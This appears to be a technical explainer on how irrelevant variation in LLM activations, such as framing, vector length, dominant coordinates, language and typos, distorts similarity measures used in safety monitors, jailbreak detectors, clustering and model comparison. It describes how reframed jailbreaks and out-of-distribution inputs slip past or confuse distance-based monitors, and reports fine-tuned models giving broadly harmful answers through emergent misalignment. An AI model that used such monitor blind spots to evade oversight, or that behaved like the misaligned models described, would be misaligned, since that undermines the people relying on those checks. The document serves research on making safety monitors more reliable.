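# Irrelevant variation in similarity measures on neural network representations, and what it does to safety analyses

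## What does the distance between two activations measure?

A similarity metric on neural network representations is any rule that scores how alike two inputs are by comparing the lists of numbers a network computes for them. Researchers apply these metrics to language models, the networks behind chatbots, to group requests or to check whether two models treat the same inputs alike. In AI safety, an analyst may use the scores to label a tight group of requests as harmful, and an operator may use them to block a conversation that lies far from everything in a reference set.

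However, a network's activations encode much more about an input than the feature an analyst has in mind. Differences in phrasing, language, format and length can all add to the distance between two activations. Two requests for the same thing may therefore be farther apart than two requests for quite different things.

### Vectors and two ways to compare them

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for every token. Each of these vectors is called an activation. A single prompt produces many activations, so the analyst has to choose which to use. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026), which describes a detector for harmful prompts, uses the activation at the last token and treats each layer separately. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), which describes a safety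 filter for software built around language models, averages the activations in the second-to-last layer over the tokens. An embedding is one vector that stands for a whole text, usually from a model trained to place similar texts close together.

Four invented prompts show how the metrics behave. Two ask how to hot-wire a car and two ask how to change a tyre. In each pair, one prompt asks directly and the other sets the question in a scene from a novel, where a mechanic explains the job to an apprentice. *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) calls what a prompt asks for its goal, and how it presents the request its framing. Suppose that a network represents each prompt with two numbers. The first is the goal, +1 for hot-wiring or −1 for the tyre, and the second is the framing, +3 for the novel or −3 for the plain question. The prompts are then the corners of a tall,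 narrow rectangle, (±1, ±3). Real activations have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and none is labelled "goal", but the arithmetic is the same.

Euclidean distance is ordinary straight-line distance:

$$d(x,y)=\|x-y\|=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (x_i-y_i)^2}$$

Two prompts are 6 apart if they differ only in framing and 2 apart if they differ only in goal. So the plain request to hot-wire a car is three times as far from the fictional version of that request as from the plain question about tyres.

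Cosine similarity compares directions and ignores length:

$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

Cosine similarity runs from 1 for vectors that point the same way, through 0 for perpendicular ones, to −1 for opposites. Here it is −0.8 for the same goal in different framing and 0.8 for different goals in the same framing, so it ranks the pairs the same way Euclidean distance does. The two measures agree because the vectors for the four prompts all have equal length. For vectors of length one, squared Euclidean distance equals $2(1-\cos(x,y))$, an identity that *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) relies on in its safety filter. Switching from distance to cosine helps when the irrelevant feature is vector length, but not when it is a direction.

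### Nuisance for which question?

Every such analysis has a property of interest, the feature of the input that it is meant to study. Nuisance variation is any difference between representations that comes from other features. In the example, an analyst who wants to group requests by goal has to treat framing as a nuisance. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) have to do the same in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*. They point out that a direct harmful request and a narrative version with the same intent can be far apart in a model's representation space, although people readily see that both ask for the same thing.

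Detecting disguised requests requires the opposite. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safety training should make it refuse, and many jailbreaks work by keeping a harmful goal and changing how it is presented. Farzam and colleagues therefore base their detector on framing. A small trained network separates framing from goal, and the detector then flags any prompt whose framing is unlike that of about 1,200 harmless ones. They need to measure differences in framing without interference from differences in goal. The same 6 units of distance are therefore an error in one project and the entire result in the other, and the vectors alone don't determine which.

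A confounder is a nuisance feature that is correlated with the property of interest in the data at hand. The four prompts contain no confounder, because each goal appears equally often in each framing. Framing becomes a confounder if we keep only the fictional request to hot-wire a car, at (1, 3), and the plain question about tyres, at (−1, −3). The distance between them is √40, about 6.3, but 36 of the 40 squared units come from framing, so an analyst who attributed the whole distance to the difference between harmful and harmless goals would overestimate how well the network separates them. An ordinary nuisance feature obscures a result, and in a balanced dataset the analyst can at least notice that the groups are wrong. A confounder is harder to notice because it produces the groups the analyst expects.

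### The larger part decides

The example uses convenient numbers, but the point behind it is general. Write a representation as $x = s + n$, where $s$ is the part that varies with the property of interest and $n$ is the nuisance part, and assume that the two are uncorrelated. Draw two inputs independently at random and call their representations $x$ and $x'$. Then

$$\|x-x'\|^2=\|s-s'\|^2+\|n-n'\|^2+2\,(s-s')\cdot(n-n')$$

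The last term averages to zero, because $s$ and $n$ are uncorrelated. As for the first two, the average squared distance between two independent draws of any random vector is twice its total variance, meaning the sum of the variances of its coordinates: each draw adds its own scatter around the mean. Writing $V_s$ and $V_n$ for the two total variances gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x-x'\|^2=2\,(V_s+V_n)$$

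The expected squared distance weights the two variances equally, so the larger one accounts for most of it. In the example, $V_s$ is 1 and $V_n$ is 9, so the expected squared distance is 20, of which 18 is due to framing. We can check this by counting. If two of the four prompts are drawn at random, with repeats allowed, the squared distance is 0, 4, 36 or 40 with equal probability, and these average 20.

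Irrelevant features can dominate the distance between two activations even if no single one is large. A hundred unrelated features, each with a tenth of the signal's variance, together have ten times the signal's variance.

Cosine follows the same balance. If the prompts sit at (±a, ±b), the cosine between two with the same goal and different framing is $(a^2-b^2)/(a^2+b^2)$, or signal variance minus nuisance variance, over the total. It turns negative as soon as the nuisance is the larger of the two. Measurements on real embeddings point the same way. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested nineteen similarity metrics on nineteen encoders, which are models that turn text into vectors. On the nine encoders where one coordinate held more than 1% of all the variance, a metric that compares only the rank order of coordinates agreed with the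 correct similarity labels better than cosine did, by 0.053 in rank correlation. On the other ten, the best alternative gained 0.001. Rescaling every vector to length one barely changed the outcome, but when Parupudi removed the dominant directions, cosine recovered most of what it had lost on the first group. (The removal also took out whatever else lay in those directions, as the paper concedes, so it is good evidence about the cause and short of proof.)

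A network can retain a feature that explains little of the variance in its activations. In the four-prompt example, a probe (a simple classifier trained on the frozen network's activations) could identify every goal correctly from the first coordinate. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to report two yes-or-no features of its input, one simple and one complicated. It got both right on inputs that weren't in its training data, but in its last hidden layer the simple feature explained over 50% of the variance and the complicated one about 5%. Distances in that layer therefore depend mostly on the simple feature, even though the network computes both equally well.

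Li and colleagues averaged the activations for typical cases of moral categories and compared opposed pairs across 23 models. The averages for respecting authority and for subverting it had a mean cosine of 0.65, which they interpret as a failure to separate virtue from vice. They may be right, but both categories concern authority, and a shared subject raises the cosine however the model represents the moral difference. If the two averages have equal length, a cosine of 0.65 still leaves 17.5% of the squared length for what distinguishes them. That is enough for a probe to separate the categories if individual cases do not scatter too widely. The paper's stronger evidence is that its probes recovered at most about a quarter of the variance in people's graded moral judgements.

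### PCA and k-means

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The first principal component is the unit vector $c$ that maximizes the variance of $c\cdot x$, the second does the same among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. Analysts often plot high-dimensional data on the first two components. For the four prompts, the first component is the framing axis, which accounts for 90% of the variance, so a plot along it alone shows two dots, one for each framing. Language can have the same effect in real data. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) projected embeddings of Swiss court summaries in German and French, and the first component recovered the two languages almost exactly. Someone looking for areas of law in that plot would have seen the summaries grouped by language instead.

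K-means sorts vectors into $k$ clusters, where the analyst picks $k$ beforehand. It looks for the clusters $C_1,\dots,C_k$, with means $m_1,\dots,m_k$, that minimise the squared error

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{x\in C_j}\|x-m_j\|^2$$

The usual algorithm assigns each vector to the nearest mean, recomputes the means, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. With two clusters, splitting the four prompts by framing puts the means at (0, 3) and (0, −3). Each prompt is 1 away from its mean, so the squared error is 4. Splitting by goal puts the means at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Each prompt is then 3 away, so the squared error is 36. Each error is four times the variance of the feature not used for the split, because splitting by one feature removes only that feature's scatter. No other split has an error below 4, so the best two clusters are "novel" and "plain question", and each contains one request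 about hot-wiring and one about tyres.

The algorithm can get stuck. If it starts from the split by goal, it stays there, because every prompt is already nearer to its own group's mean than to the other group's. Analysts guard against poor starts by running the algorithm several times and keeping the result with the lowest error, which here is the split by framing.

Dropping the second coordinate reverses these results without any change to the prompts or the network. Prompts with the same goal now coincide, prompts with different goals are 2 apart with a cosine of −1, and k-means splits the prompts by goal without error. In a real model, the analyst has to find the direction to drop, and dropping it may also remove some of the signal.

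### Flagging unusual inputs

Safety monitors often use a third metric, which adjusts for how much the reference data vary in each direction. The Mahalanobis distance of a vector from a set with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ (the table of variances and covariances of the coordinates) is

$$d_M(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

Mahalanobis distance rescales the data so that every direction has the same spread, then measures distance from the mean in standard deviations. For the four prompts, the rescaling shrinks the framing coordinate to ±1. Same-goal pairs and same-framing pairs are then both 2 apart, so k-means no longer favors splitting the prompts by framing, but a split by goal only ties with it.

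*AdaptiveGuard* uses Mahalanobis distance in a typical way. It measures how far a new input is from the mean of known safe inputs and from the mean of known unsafe ones, and flags the input if the smaller distance exceeds a threshold. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) measures the distance from the mean of a trusted dataset. Ganguly and colleagues compared Mahalanobis with Euclidean distance on embeddings of 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts. A random toxic text was further from the safe texts than a random safe one was 73.3% of the time by Euclidean distance and 94.4% of the time by Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis distance therefore separates the two sets better, but that doesn't establish that it detects toxicity. In the paper's main benchmarks, the safe texts come from collections of chatbot instructions and the harmful ones from other datasets, such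 as collections of toxic comments, so the source of a text is a confounder.

Mahalanobis distance can also give a nuisance variable more influence. Suppose the reference set contains only plain questions, so the framing coordinate has a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of about 0.5, while the goal coordinate has a standard deviation of 1. A harmless question about tyres written as a story is then 12 standard deviations out, while the plain request to hot-wire a car is only 1 standard deviation out and passes.

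In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) started with a guard model, a classifier that labels conversations as safe or unsafe, and added a Mahalanobis score computed from its activations. With the threshold set so that 1% of ordinary safe conversations raised an alarm, the share of unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour that the monitor caught rose from 38.8% to 44.8%. But the combined monitor also flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili, none of which the guard model alone had flagged. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the reference data cut the false alarms to 7.6% without changing the catch rate, presumably because even a few examples give the reference data some spread in the direction of language. The detector had correctly identified the Swahili conversations as unlike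 the training data, but that difference was irrelevant to whether they were safe.

### Grouping requests and comparing models

Clustering is useful when nobody knows in advance what to look for. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that the AI company Anthropic built to study how people use its Claude models. The company used it to find a network of automated accounts that were producing spam for search engines, a pattern that no single conversation would have revealed. The system runs k-means on embeddings of short descriptions, not of the raw conversations. A language model writes each description about one aspect of a conversation, such as its topic, which removes much of the framing before the system computes any distances.

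Comparisons between models use the similarities between inputs within each model. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) scores the similarity of every pair of inputs in each of two systems, then correlates the two sets of scores. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) makes a similar comparison and gives a single number, with 1 for a perfect match. Neither method requires the two systems to share coordinates, but both are affected by whatever dominates the distances within each system.

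Such scores can track behaviour. Li and colleagues trained a model to bring the similarities between its representations of actions closer to those implied by human moral judgements. Across the starting model and 20 checkpoints, the RSA score accounted for 86% of the variation in how often jailbreaks succeeded. However, successive checkpoints of one training run are far from independent evidence.

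*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) uses CKA to find where fine-tuning, meaning further training on new data, has changed a model. It measures how far each layer has drifted on 300 harmful prompts, divides that by the drift on 300 harmless ones, and treats a ratio above 1 as a change specific to safety. In one model the ratio reached 2.27 in the deeper layers and 2.21 in the early layers, but the paper dismisses the early-layer result as noise because the drift there was tiny in absolute terms. The harmful and harmless prompts come from different datasets, however, and probably also differ in style and subject. A change in how the model represents style or subject could also push the ratio above 1.

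## Why does irrelevant variation often make up most of a distance?

A distance between activations depends mostly on whatever varies most, which in a neural network is often not what the analyst is studying. Part of the reason is geometric, because a few coordinates can have very large values, or vectors can differ greatly in length, and standard metrics count both in full even if the network barely uses them. The rest comes from training, which tends to produce more variance for features that are simple, common or learned early, even when the network computes other features just as accurately.

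### A few coordinates can decide the score

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, examined BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, four early language models built on the transformer, the architecture behind today's chatbots. Their method relies on the fact that cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate:

$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_{i}\frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

One study averaged each coordinate's contribution to cosine similarity over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. The XLNet and GPT-2 models it tested have 768 coordinates per layer, so equal contributions would be about 0.13% each. In the second-to-last layer of XLNet, a single coordinate supplied 99.6% of the average cosine. In the final layer of GPT-2, three coordinates supplied 97%. In Word2Vec and GloVe, older models that give each word one fixed vector, the largest contribution was under 11%.

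A coordinate that contributes a lot to the average cosine distorts comparisons between pairs of tokens when it also varies a lot from token to token. If it had the value 180 for every token, it would push every cosine towards 1, but the differences between pairs would still come from the other coordinates. (The dominant coordinate in XLNet's final layer does average 180, while the others average close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.77.) To test for this distortion, Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the largest contributors, recomputed the cosine for the same pairs, and measured how much of the variance in the original scores the new scores explained. In XLNet's final layer, the new scores explained only 2.8% after one of the 768 coordinates was deleted, so that coordinate almost entirely determined which pairs counted as similar. Deleting one coordinate in BERT's second-to-last layer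 reduced the figure to 4.6%. In GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the effect was spread over a few more coordinates, and the new scores explained 23% and 30% in the final layer after three were deleted.

The coordinates that dominate cosine similarity had much less influence on the models' predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel set each coordinate to zero in turn and measured how much the model's predicted word probabilities changed, over 10,000 predictions. In XLNet and GPT-2, removing the dominant coordinates hardly changed the predictions. The mismatch was milder in BERT, and a dominant coordinate often did matter more than a typical one, though far less than its share of the cosine would suggest. The mismatch can arise because a similarity metric leaves out the learned weights by which the next step of the network multiplies each coordinate, and a large number with a small weight has little effect.

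The dominant coordinates mostly responded to full stops and to the first position in the text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, two tokens in first position had an average cosine similarity above 0.99 regardless of the words, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. This effect is a nuisance when studying word meaning but would be a useful finding when studying how the model tracks position.

The remedy that worked best was standardisation: subtract each coordinate's mean over a corpus and divide by its standard deviation,

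$$z_i=\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

After standardisation, every coordinate has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so no single coordinate can dominate. Timkey and van Schijndel compared similarities between vectors with four standard sets of human ratings of word similarity. Standardised vectors matched the ratings better than raw ones in every layer of every model, except the early layers of BERT. Subtracting the mean alone was not enough in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because it leaves the variance unchanged. Removing the seven largest principal components failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. On raw cosine, the late layers seemed to have lost much of what the middle layers encoded about word meaning. After standardisation, the late layers did about as well as the middle layers or better, which showed that they still encoded this information.

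Standardisation rescales each coordinate separately, so it helps when a nuisance is concentrated in one or two of them. If framing were spread along a diagonal, with a little in each of 768 coordinates, no single coordinate would vary unusually and standardisation would barely reduce framing's effect on the distance. Even when standardisation works, it only makes the coordinates count equally, so framing can still matter as much as the goal, as it did under Mahalanobis distance in the four-prompt example.

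### Vector length

Length caused a more recent error in work on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked whether distance could predict which questions would get harmful answers. Before fine-tuning the model, they averaged its activations over the training prompts and measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from that average. Then they fine-tuned the model and had another language model grade its answers from 0 to 100 for harmfulness.

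Using one minus the cosine as the distance, they found that prompts closer to the training data got worse answers in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Each correlation is between averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer where it was strongest, so predictions for single prompts would be much less accurate. With Euclidean distance, the correlation for Google's Gemma 3, trained on insecure code, had the opposite sign, so prompts farther from the training data appeared to get more harmful answers.

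To see why, split the squared distance between a prompt $x$ and the average $c$ into two parts, where $\theta$ is the angle between them:

$$\|x-c\|^2=(\|x\|-\|c\|)^2+2\,\|x\|\,\|c\|\,(1-\cos\theta)$$

The first part depends only on length, while the second contains the difference in direction multiplied by both lengths. In Gemma 3, the activations had an average length of about 62,000, and their cosines with the training average all fell between 0.95 and 0.99. Two vectors of length 62,000 are about 8,800 apart if their cosine is 0.99 and about 19,600 apart if it is 0.95. A difference in length of 20,000, about a third of the average, therefore adds more to the distance than the largest difference in direction in the set. Lengths varied widely, and their correlation with Euclidean distance was 0.99. Longer activations also went with more harmful answers, at a correlation of 0.75, so larger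 Euclidean distances did too.

The same base model trained on bad medical advice did not show the reversal, but the agreement between the two metrics there isn't very reassuring. Longer activations were closer to the medical training average, with a correlation of −0.89 between length and distance. The formula allows this because distance grows with length only for vectors that are long compared with $c$, and shrinks with length for short ones. Longer activations again went with more harmful answers, so Euclidean distance would have correlated negatively with harmfulness even if it had measured only length.

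Someone who only wants to predict which prompts will get harmful answers should probably use length, since it predicts them fairly well. But length is a confounder for the claim that harmful answers come from similarity in content. Switching to cosine still leaves another possible explanation. For the three training datasets made up of requests for advice, prompts closer to the training data also tended to be more open-ended, which left the model more freedom in how to answer. Li and colleagues found no such pattern for the fourth dataset, insecure code, so it gives better evidence that the cosine result reflects more than open-endedness. The cosines were also squeezed between 0.95 and 0.99, so a rule that counts two inputs as similar above 0.9, for example, would have grouped every prompt in the study with the insecure code.

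### Rescaling every direction

If a few large directions cause the trouble, Mahalanobis distance seems the natural cure, since it gives every direction the same spread. Its weights are easiest to see along the principal directions $v_j$ of the reference data, where $\lambda_j$ is the variance along each:

$$d_M(x)^2=\sum_j\frac{\big(v_j\cdot(x-\mu)\big)^2}{\lambda_j}$$

Dividing by $\lambda_j$ also enlarges the small directions, and gives an enormous weight to any direction in which the reference data hardly vary. Analysts usually add a small constant to every variance. This regularisation prevents division by zero and limits how large the weights can get.

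Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) hit that ceiling in *SCARCE*. To estimate how often rare failures such as jailbreaks occur, they needed to score how close a model's response lies to known jailbreaks. They took activations from Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe, and used a small network to compress each one to 64 numbers, scaled to length one. In 56 of the 64 dimensions, the variance was at the floor of 0.00001, which gives a weight of 100,000. The weights were around 60 in the dimensions with real variation. A stray deviation of 0.01 in one of the 56 therefore adds 10 to the squared distance. To add as much in a dimension with real variation, a response would have to move by 0.41, which is a long way for vectors of length one.

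The resulting distance barely separated jailbreaks from other responses. Across five turns of an attack, the gap between the two group averages ranged from −0.14 to 0.19 standard deviations. Estimates of the jailbreak rate based on this distance were off by 56.6% on average, while estimates based on position along the first principal component alone were off by 2.6%. The 2.6% figure overstates the accuracy of the second method, because the reference rates were themselves uncertain by about 28% either way, but that uncertainty can't explain such a large gap. Wang and colleagues also tried five other ways of weighting the centre of the jailbreak group, but none helped because the problem was in the covariance matrix. A larger constant would limit the amplification but also bring the result closer to plain Euclidean distance.

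Mahalanobis distance can work well. It was among the five best scores in an earlier test on images of handwritten digits, where the network had been trained specifically to separate failures from normal cases. But the Llama Guard result rules out a general rule that high-variance directions are nuisance and low-variance ones are signal. The direction with the most variance was mostly about punctuation and position in XLNet, while in Llama Guard it was close to the property of interest, presumably because the developers had trained the model to tell safe from unsafe. Mahalanobis distance lost that advantage by scaling all directions to equal variance. The variances alone are not enough to distinguish the two cases.

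### One easy feature and one hard feature

Dominant coordinates and floors on variance are quirks that an analyst can look for. A network can also have a more ordinary imbalance, in which every feature it represents is useful but some take up far more of the variance than others. The cleanest evidence comes from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024), which reports the original experiments on the network that computed a simple and a complicated feature equally well.

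The input to that network was a list of 32 zeros and ones. One output had to copy a particular number from the list. Another had to report whether the sum of four other numbers was odd, which is much harder to learn, because changing any one of the four always changes the answer. The remaining 27 numbers were irrelevant. Lampinen and colleagues looked at the trained network's last hidden layer, where the two features have the same job: each determines one output. They predicted the activations $\phi$ from the value $f$ of one feature by linear regression and recorded the share of variance explained,

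$$R^2_f=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\phi-Wf\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\phi\|^2}$$

where $W$ holds the regression weights and the activations have had their mean subtracted. This is the measure behind the shares mentioned earlier, over 50% for the easy feature and about 5% for the hard one.

The larger a feature's share of the variance, the more it affects distances. Suppose a yes-or-no feature has each value half the time and explains a share $p$ of the total variance $V$. Two random inputs with the same value of the feature have an expected squared distance of $2(1-p)V$, because only the remaining variance separates them. If their values differ, the gap between the two group averages adds $4pV$, which brings the total to $2(1+p)V$. With $p$ at 0.5, inputs that differ in the feature are three times as far apart in squared distance as inputs that share it. With $p$ at 0.05, they are only about 10% farther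 apart in squared distance, or 5% in ordinary distance. Distances between individual pairs vary by much more than that, so an analyst browsing nearest neighbours would keep seeing the easy feature and probably miss the hard one.

Yet the network used both features. Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the average activations with and without a feature, then added or subtracted multiples of it. Moving along the easy feature's direction flipped the easy answers and left the hard ones alone, and the reverse held for the hard feature unless the movement was extremely large. Flipping the hard answers took a much smaller movement because the hard feature has a smaller variance. This is a problem for monitors based on distance, since a small movement in activation space can completely change one of the network's outputs.

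### Why the easy feature takes up more room

One cause is the order in which the network learns the features. It learned the easy feature almost at once. Even before training, a linear classifier could read that feature from the last hidden layer with at least 98% accuracy. The variance due to the easy feature kept increasing long after the network had mastered it, and increased most while performance on the hard feature was improving fastest. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature first and added the easy one afterwards, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still accounted for more of the variance.

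The other cause is that a network can compute a complicated feature in several ways, and these do not produce equivalent activations. For example, a network can compute XOR ("exactly one of X and Y is on") by using one hidden unit for "at least one is on" and another for "both are on", then subtracting the second from the first. Or it can use one unit for "only X is on" and another for "only Y is on", then add them.

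| X, Y | Exactly one on? | Units "at least one", "both" | Units "only X", "only Y" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | no | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 1, 0 | yes | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 0, 1 | yes | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1, 1 | no | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

Both versions always give the right answer, but they discard different information. The first code no longer distinguishes X alone from Y alone, and the second no longer distinguishes the case with neither from the case with both, so no formula can fully recover either code from the other. In the first code, the two inputs with the answer "no" are also farther from each other (1.41) than from the inputs with the answer "yes" (1). The answer explains only a third of the variance in either code, even though the units do nothing except compute it. The rest comes from intermediate steps. A feature that the network just copies has no intermediate steps, and all sensible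 ways of encoding it are the same up to a linear transformation.

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether intermediate steps explained the gap by counting all the variance associated with any of the 16 possible patterns of the hard feature's four inputs, not just the variance explained by its final value. A large gap remained when both features were trained together. When the network learned the hard feature first and all the patterns were counted, the gap vanished, and in some cases the hard feature had slightly more variance than the easy one. The intermediate steps and the order of learning therefore both seem necessary to explain the imbalance.

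Other properties of the training data had similar effects. A feature present in 10% of the examples explained less variance than an equally difficult one present in 50%, even though the network got both right. In small transformers trained on simple English sentences, features with many possible values, such as which noun is the subject, explained more variance near the output than features with only two, such as whether that noun is plural. These effects don't depend on how much a feature matters to a safety analyst. Harmful requests that are rare in the training data, or that a model can recognise only by combining several cues, may plausibly account for a small share of the variance, though experiments on small networks don't show whether they do.

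Harder features sometimes explain more variance than easier ones. Lampinen and colleagues trained image networks to report the colour, texture and shape of an object. In ResNets, a common design, shape explained the most variance although it was the hardest of the three to learn, and the order changed again in a related task with several objects. In small networks trained with both dropout, which switches off random units during training, and Adam, a popular training algorithm, the hard feature ended up explaining slightly more variance than the easy one. An analyst can expect some imbalance in an unfamiliar model but can't be sure of its direction without measuring it.

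### Effects on PCA and RSA

A plot of the first two principal components of the two-feature network shows two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature. The hard feature is mixed evenly through both clusters and shows up only in later components. Someone who had only this plot would conclude that the network does something very simple and would miss half of what it computes.

Comparisons between networks have the same problem, and networks that compute different things can get higher RSA scores than networks that compute the same thing. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen and colleagues compared a network trained on both an easy and a hard feature with networks trained on only one. By RSA, it was very similar to the networks that computed only the easy feature and very different from those that computed only the hard one. Even networks trained on the same hard feature were not very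 similar to each other. When networks were trained on several features at once, those trained on hard features were less similar to each other than to networks trained on easy features of the same inputs, which could not do the hard tasks at all.

Both causes of the imbalance are at work here. The easy features dominate the similarities within each network, and every network encodes an easy feature in much the same way. Two networks that have learned the same hard feature may have settled on different codes for it, so their similarities disagree even though their answers don't. A high RSA score can therefore come from agreement on a few easy features, and a low score doesn't show that two networks compute different things. (Networks can also match because of features of the inputs that neither was trained to report, which is a separate problem.)

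Lampinen and colleagues doubt that changing the metric would be enough to avoid this problem. Cosine similarity showed much the same bias in their experiments. Ignoring variance altogether would introduce a different bias, because most directions in a network may have no effect on its output. In the two-feature network, all but two dimensions of the last hidden layer are irrelevant to what the network does, so a metric that weighted them all equally would measure mostly noise, much as the Mahalanobis distance did on the Llama Guard activations. Lampinen and colleagues put more emphasis on describing a system's behaviour completely and then checking which parts of the representation cause it, which is easy for a network with two outputs but much harder for a chatbot.

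### How far a typo moves an activation

Typing errors can show how large irrelevant variation is in the language models that people use, since they rarely change what a message means. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) replaced single letters with characters from neighbouring keys in 100 prompts of 100 to 300 words, and compared the activations before and after in versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 4. At the position of the typo, the activation turned by 43 to 56 degrees on average, depending on the model and layer (a cosine between 0.73 and 0.56), while its length hardly changed. For comparison, they report an average angle of 34.6 degrees between the activations of different prompts in Llama 3.1.

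The two figures come from different positions in the prompt, so they don't show that a typo changes an activation more than a completely different request does. David and colleagues measured the 34.6 degrees at the marker that ends the user's message. That marker is the same token in every prompt, so its activations have something in common whatever the request, whereas at the typo one token has replaced another. A fairer comparison would be the angle between activations for two different words in the same position, which could well be larger than 34.6 degrees.

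The effect of a typo also fades quickly. About ten tokens later, the rotation had fallen below 15% of its original size. The table below shows the effects that remained at the end-of-message marker in Llama 3.1, where the comparison with different prompts is fair. Its last column converts each angle to a squared distance, assuming vectors of equal length.

| Change to the prompt | Tokens before the marker | Rotation at the marker | Squared distance, as a share of that between prompts |
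|---|---|---|---|
| Missing space | 10 | 3.4° | 1% |
| Neighbouring key | 10 | 4.7° | 2% |
| Question mark replaced by full stop | 1 | 7.9° | 5% |
| Question mark replaced by slash | 1 | 26.4° | 59% |
| A different prompt | – | 34.6° | 100% |

A typo in the middle of a long message adds very little to distances at the last token. Changes at the very end add much more, and in a short message every word is near the end. When David and colleagues changed "France" to "Crance" in "What is the capital of France?", the activation at the end of the message turned by 44.2 degrees, although the model pointed out the misspelling and still answered Paris. An analyst who works with last-token activations can therefore mostly ignore spelling in long prompts, but should worry about final punctuation and short prompts. Averaging over all tokens dilutes an isolated typo, but if a user mistypes every other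 word, most of the activations in the average shift.

Stray text can have a larger effect than typing errors. In the study of emergent misalignment, Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the end of eight questions, making 200 variants of each. Differences among these variants accounted for 31% to 64% of the variance in the models' activations, depending on the model. Part of that may reflect differences in the answers, because the activations were averaged over the response. Depending on the model, the average harmfulness of the fine-tuned models' answers varied by 52 to 74 points out of 100 between variants of the same question. The random tokens did not change what the question meant but did change how the model behaved, so whether they count as nuisance depends on which of the two an analyst wants to study. Distance from the training data had almost no correlation with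 harmfulness across the variants (−0.12 to −0.06), while a direction fitted to predict harmfulness had a correlation of 0.53 to 0.75. This suggests that the activations did move in a way related to harmfulness, but that this movement made up only a small part of the total distance.

### What changes with the instruction

Instructions are a more systematic influence. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, gave models the same texts or images under two different instructions and compared the activations at the last token of the prompt. In one pair, the first instruction asked for a story's topic and the second asked what emotion it expressed. In six models and six datasets, the change in activations, measured as a normalised squared distance, was between 0.0001 and 0.01 in the early layers. It grew almost steadily with depth and reached 0.1 to 1 near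 the top. An analyst who pools prompts with different instructions will therefore pick up much more variation from the instruction in late layers than in early ones.

To find out what kind of movement this was, Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted increasingly flexible transformations from the activations under one instruction to those under the other, and tested each on held-out inputs. The simplest transformation, which adds the same vector to every input's activations, explained the largest share of the change. General linear mixing of the coordinates came next, followed by rotation with uniform scaling. Scaling each axis separately added little, as did a nonlinear transformation.

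They sorted the pairs of instructions into six groups, and the growth with depth appeared in all of them. The groups differed more in the type of movement. Switching between two yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text expresses joy and whether it expresses sadness, involved more rotation and mixing than other switches. This was true whether or not the questions concerned the same attribute.

If an instruction shifts all activations by the same vector, the distances between inputs with that instruction don't change. Suppose a dataset pools inputs with two instructions, one of which adds a vector $b$ to every activation, and let $V$ be the total variance of the activations under each instruction. The expected squared distance between two random inputs is $2V$ if they have the same instruction and $2V+\|b\|^2$ if they have different ones. If $b$ is large, the main clusters will correspond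 to the instructions. Subtracting the mean activation for each instruction removes the shift exactly, provided that both instructions were used with the same mix of inputs.

It doesn't remove the mixing, which changes the distances among the inputs themselves. In the deeper layers, the activations for stories grouped more clearly by emotion when the model was asked about emotion than when it was asked about topic. The stories were the same in both cases, so the question partly determines which of their features dominates a distance.

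## What does clustering find when an irrelevant feature is prominent?

If the features that vary most dominate distances, an algorithm that groups activations without labels should tend to group them by those features, even when the analyst is looking for something else. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* by adding irrelevant features to prompts. They were examining methods for extracting a language model's knowledge, so the property of interest was the correct answer to a question.

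### Looking for knowledge without labels

A language model can give a false answer even when its activations contain the information needed for the true one, for example because it learned to imitate people who get the question wrong. A probe might recover the true answer, but training one normally requires labelled examples, which people can't provide for questions they can't answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed a method that works without labels, called contrast-consistent search (CCS).

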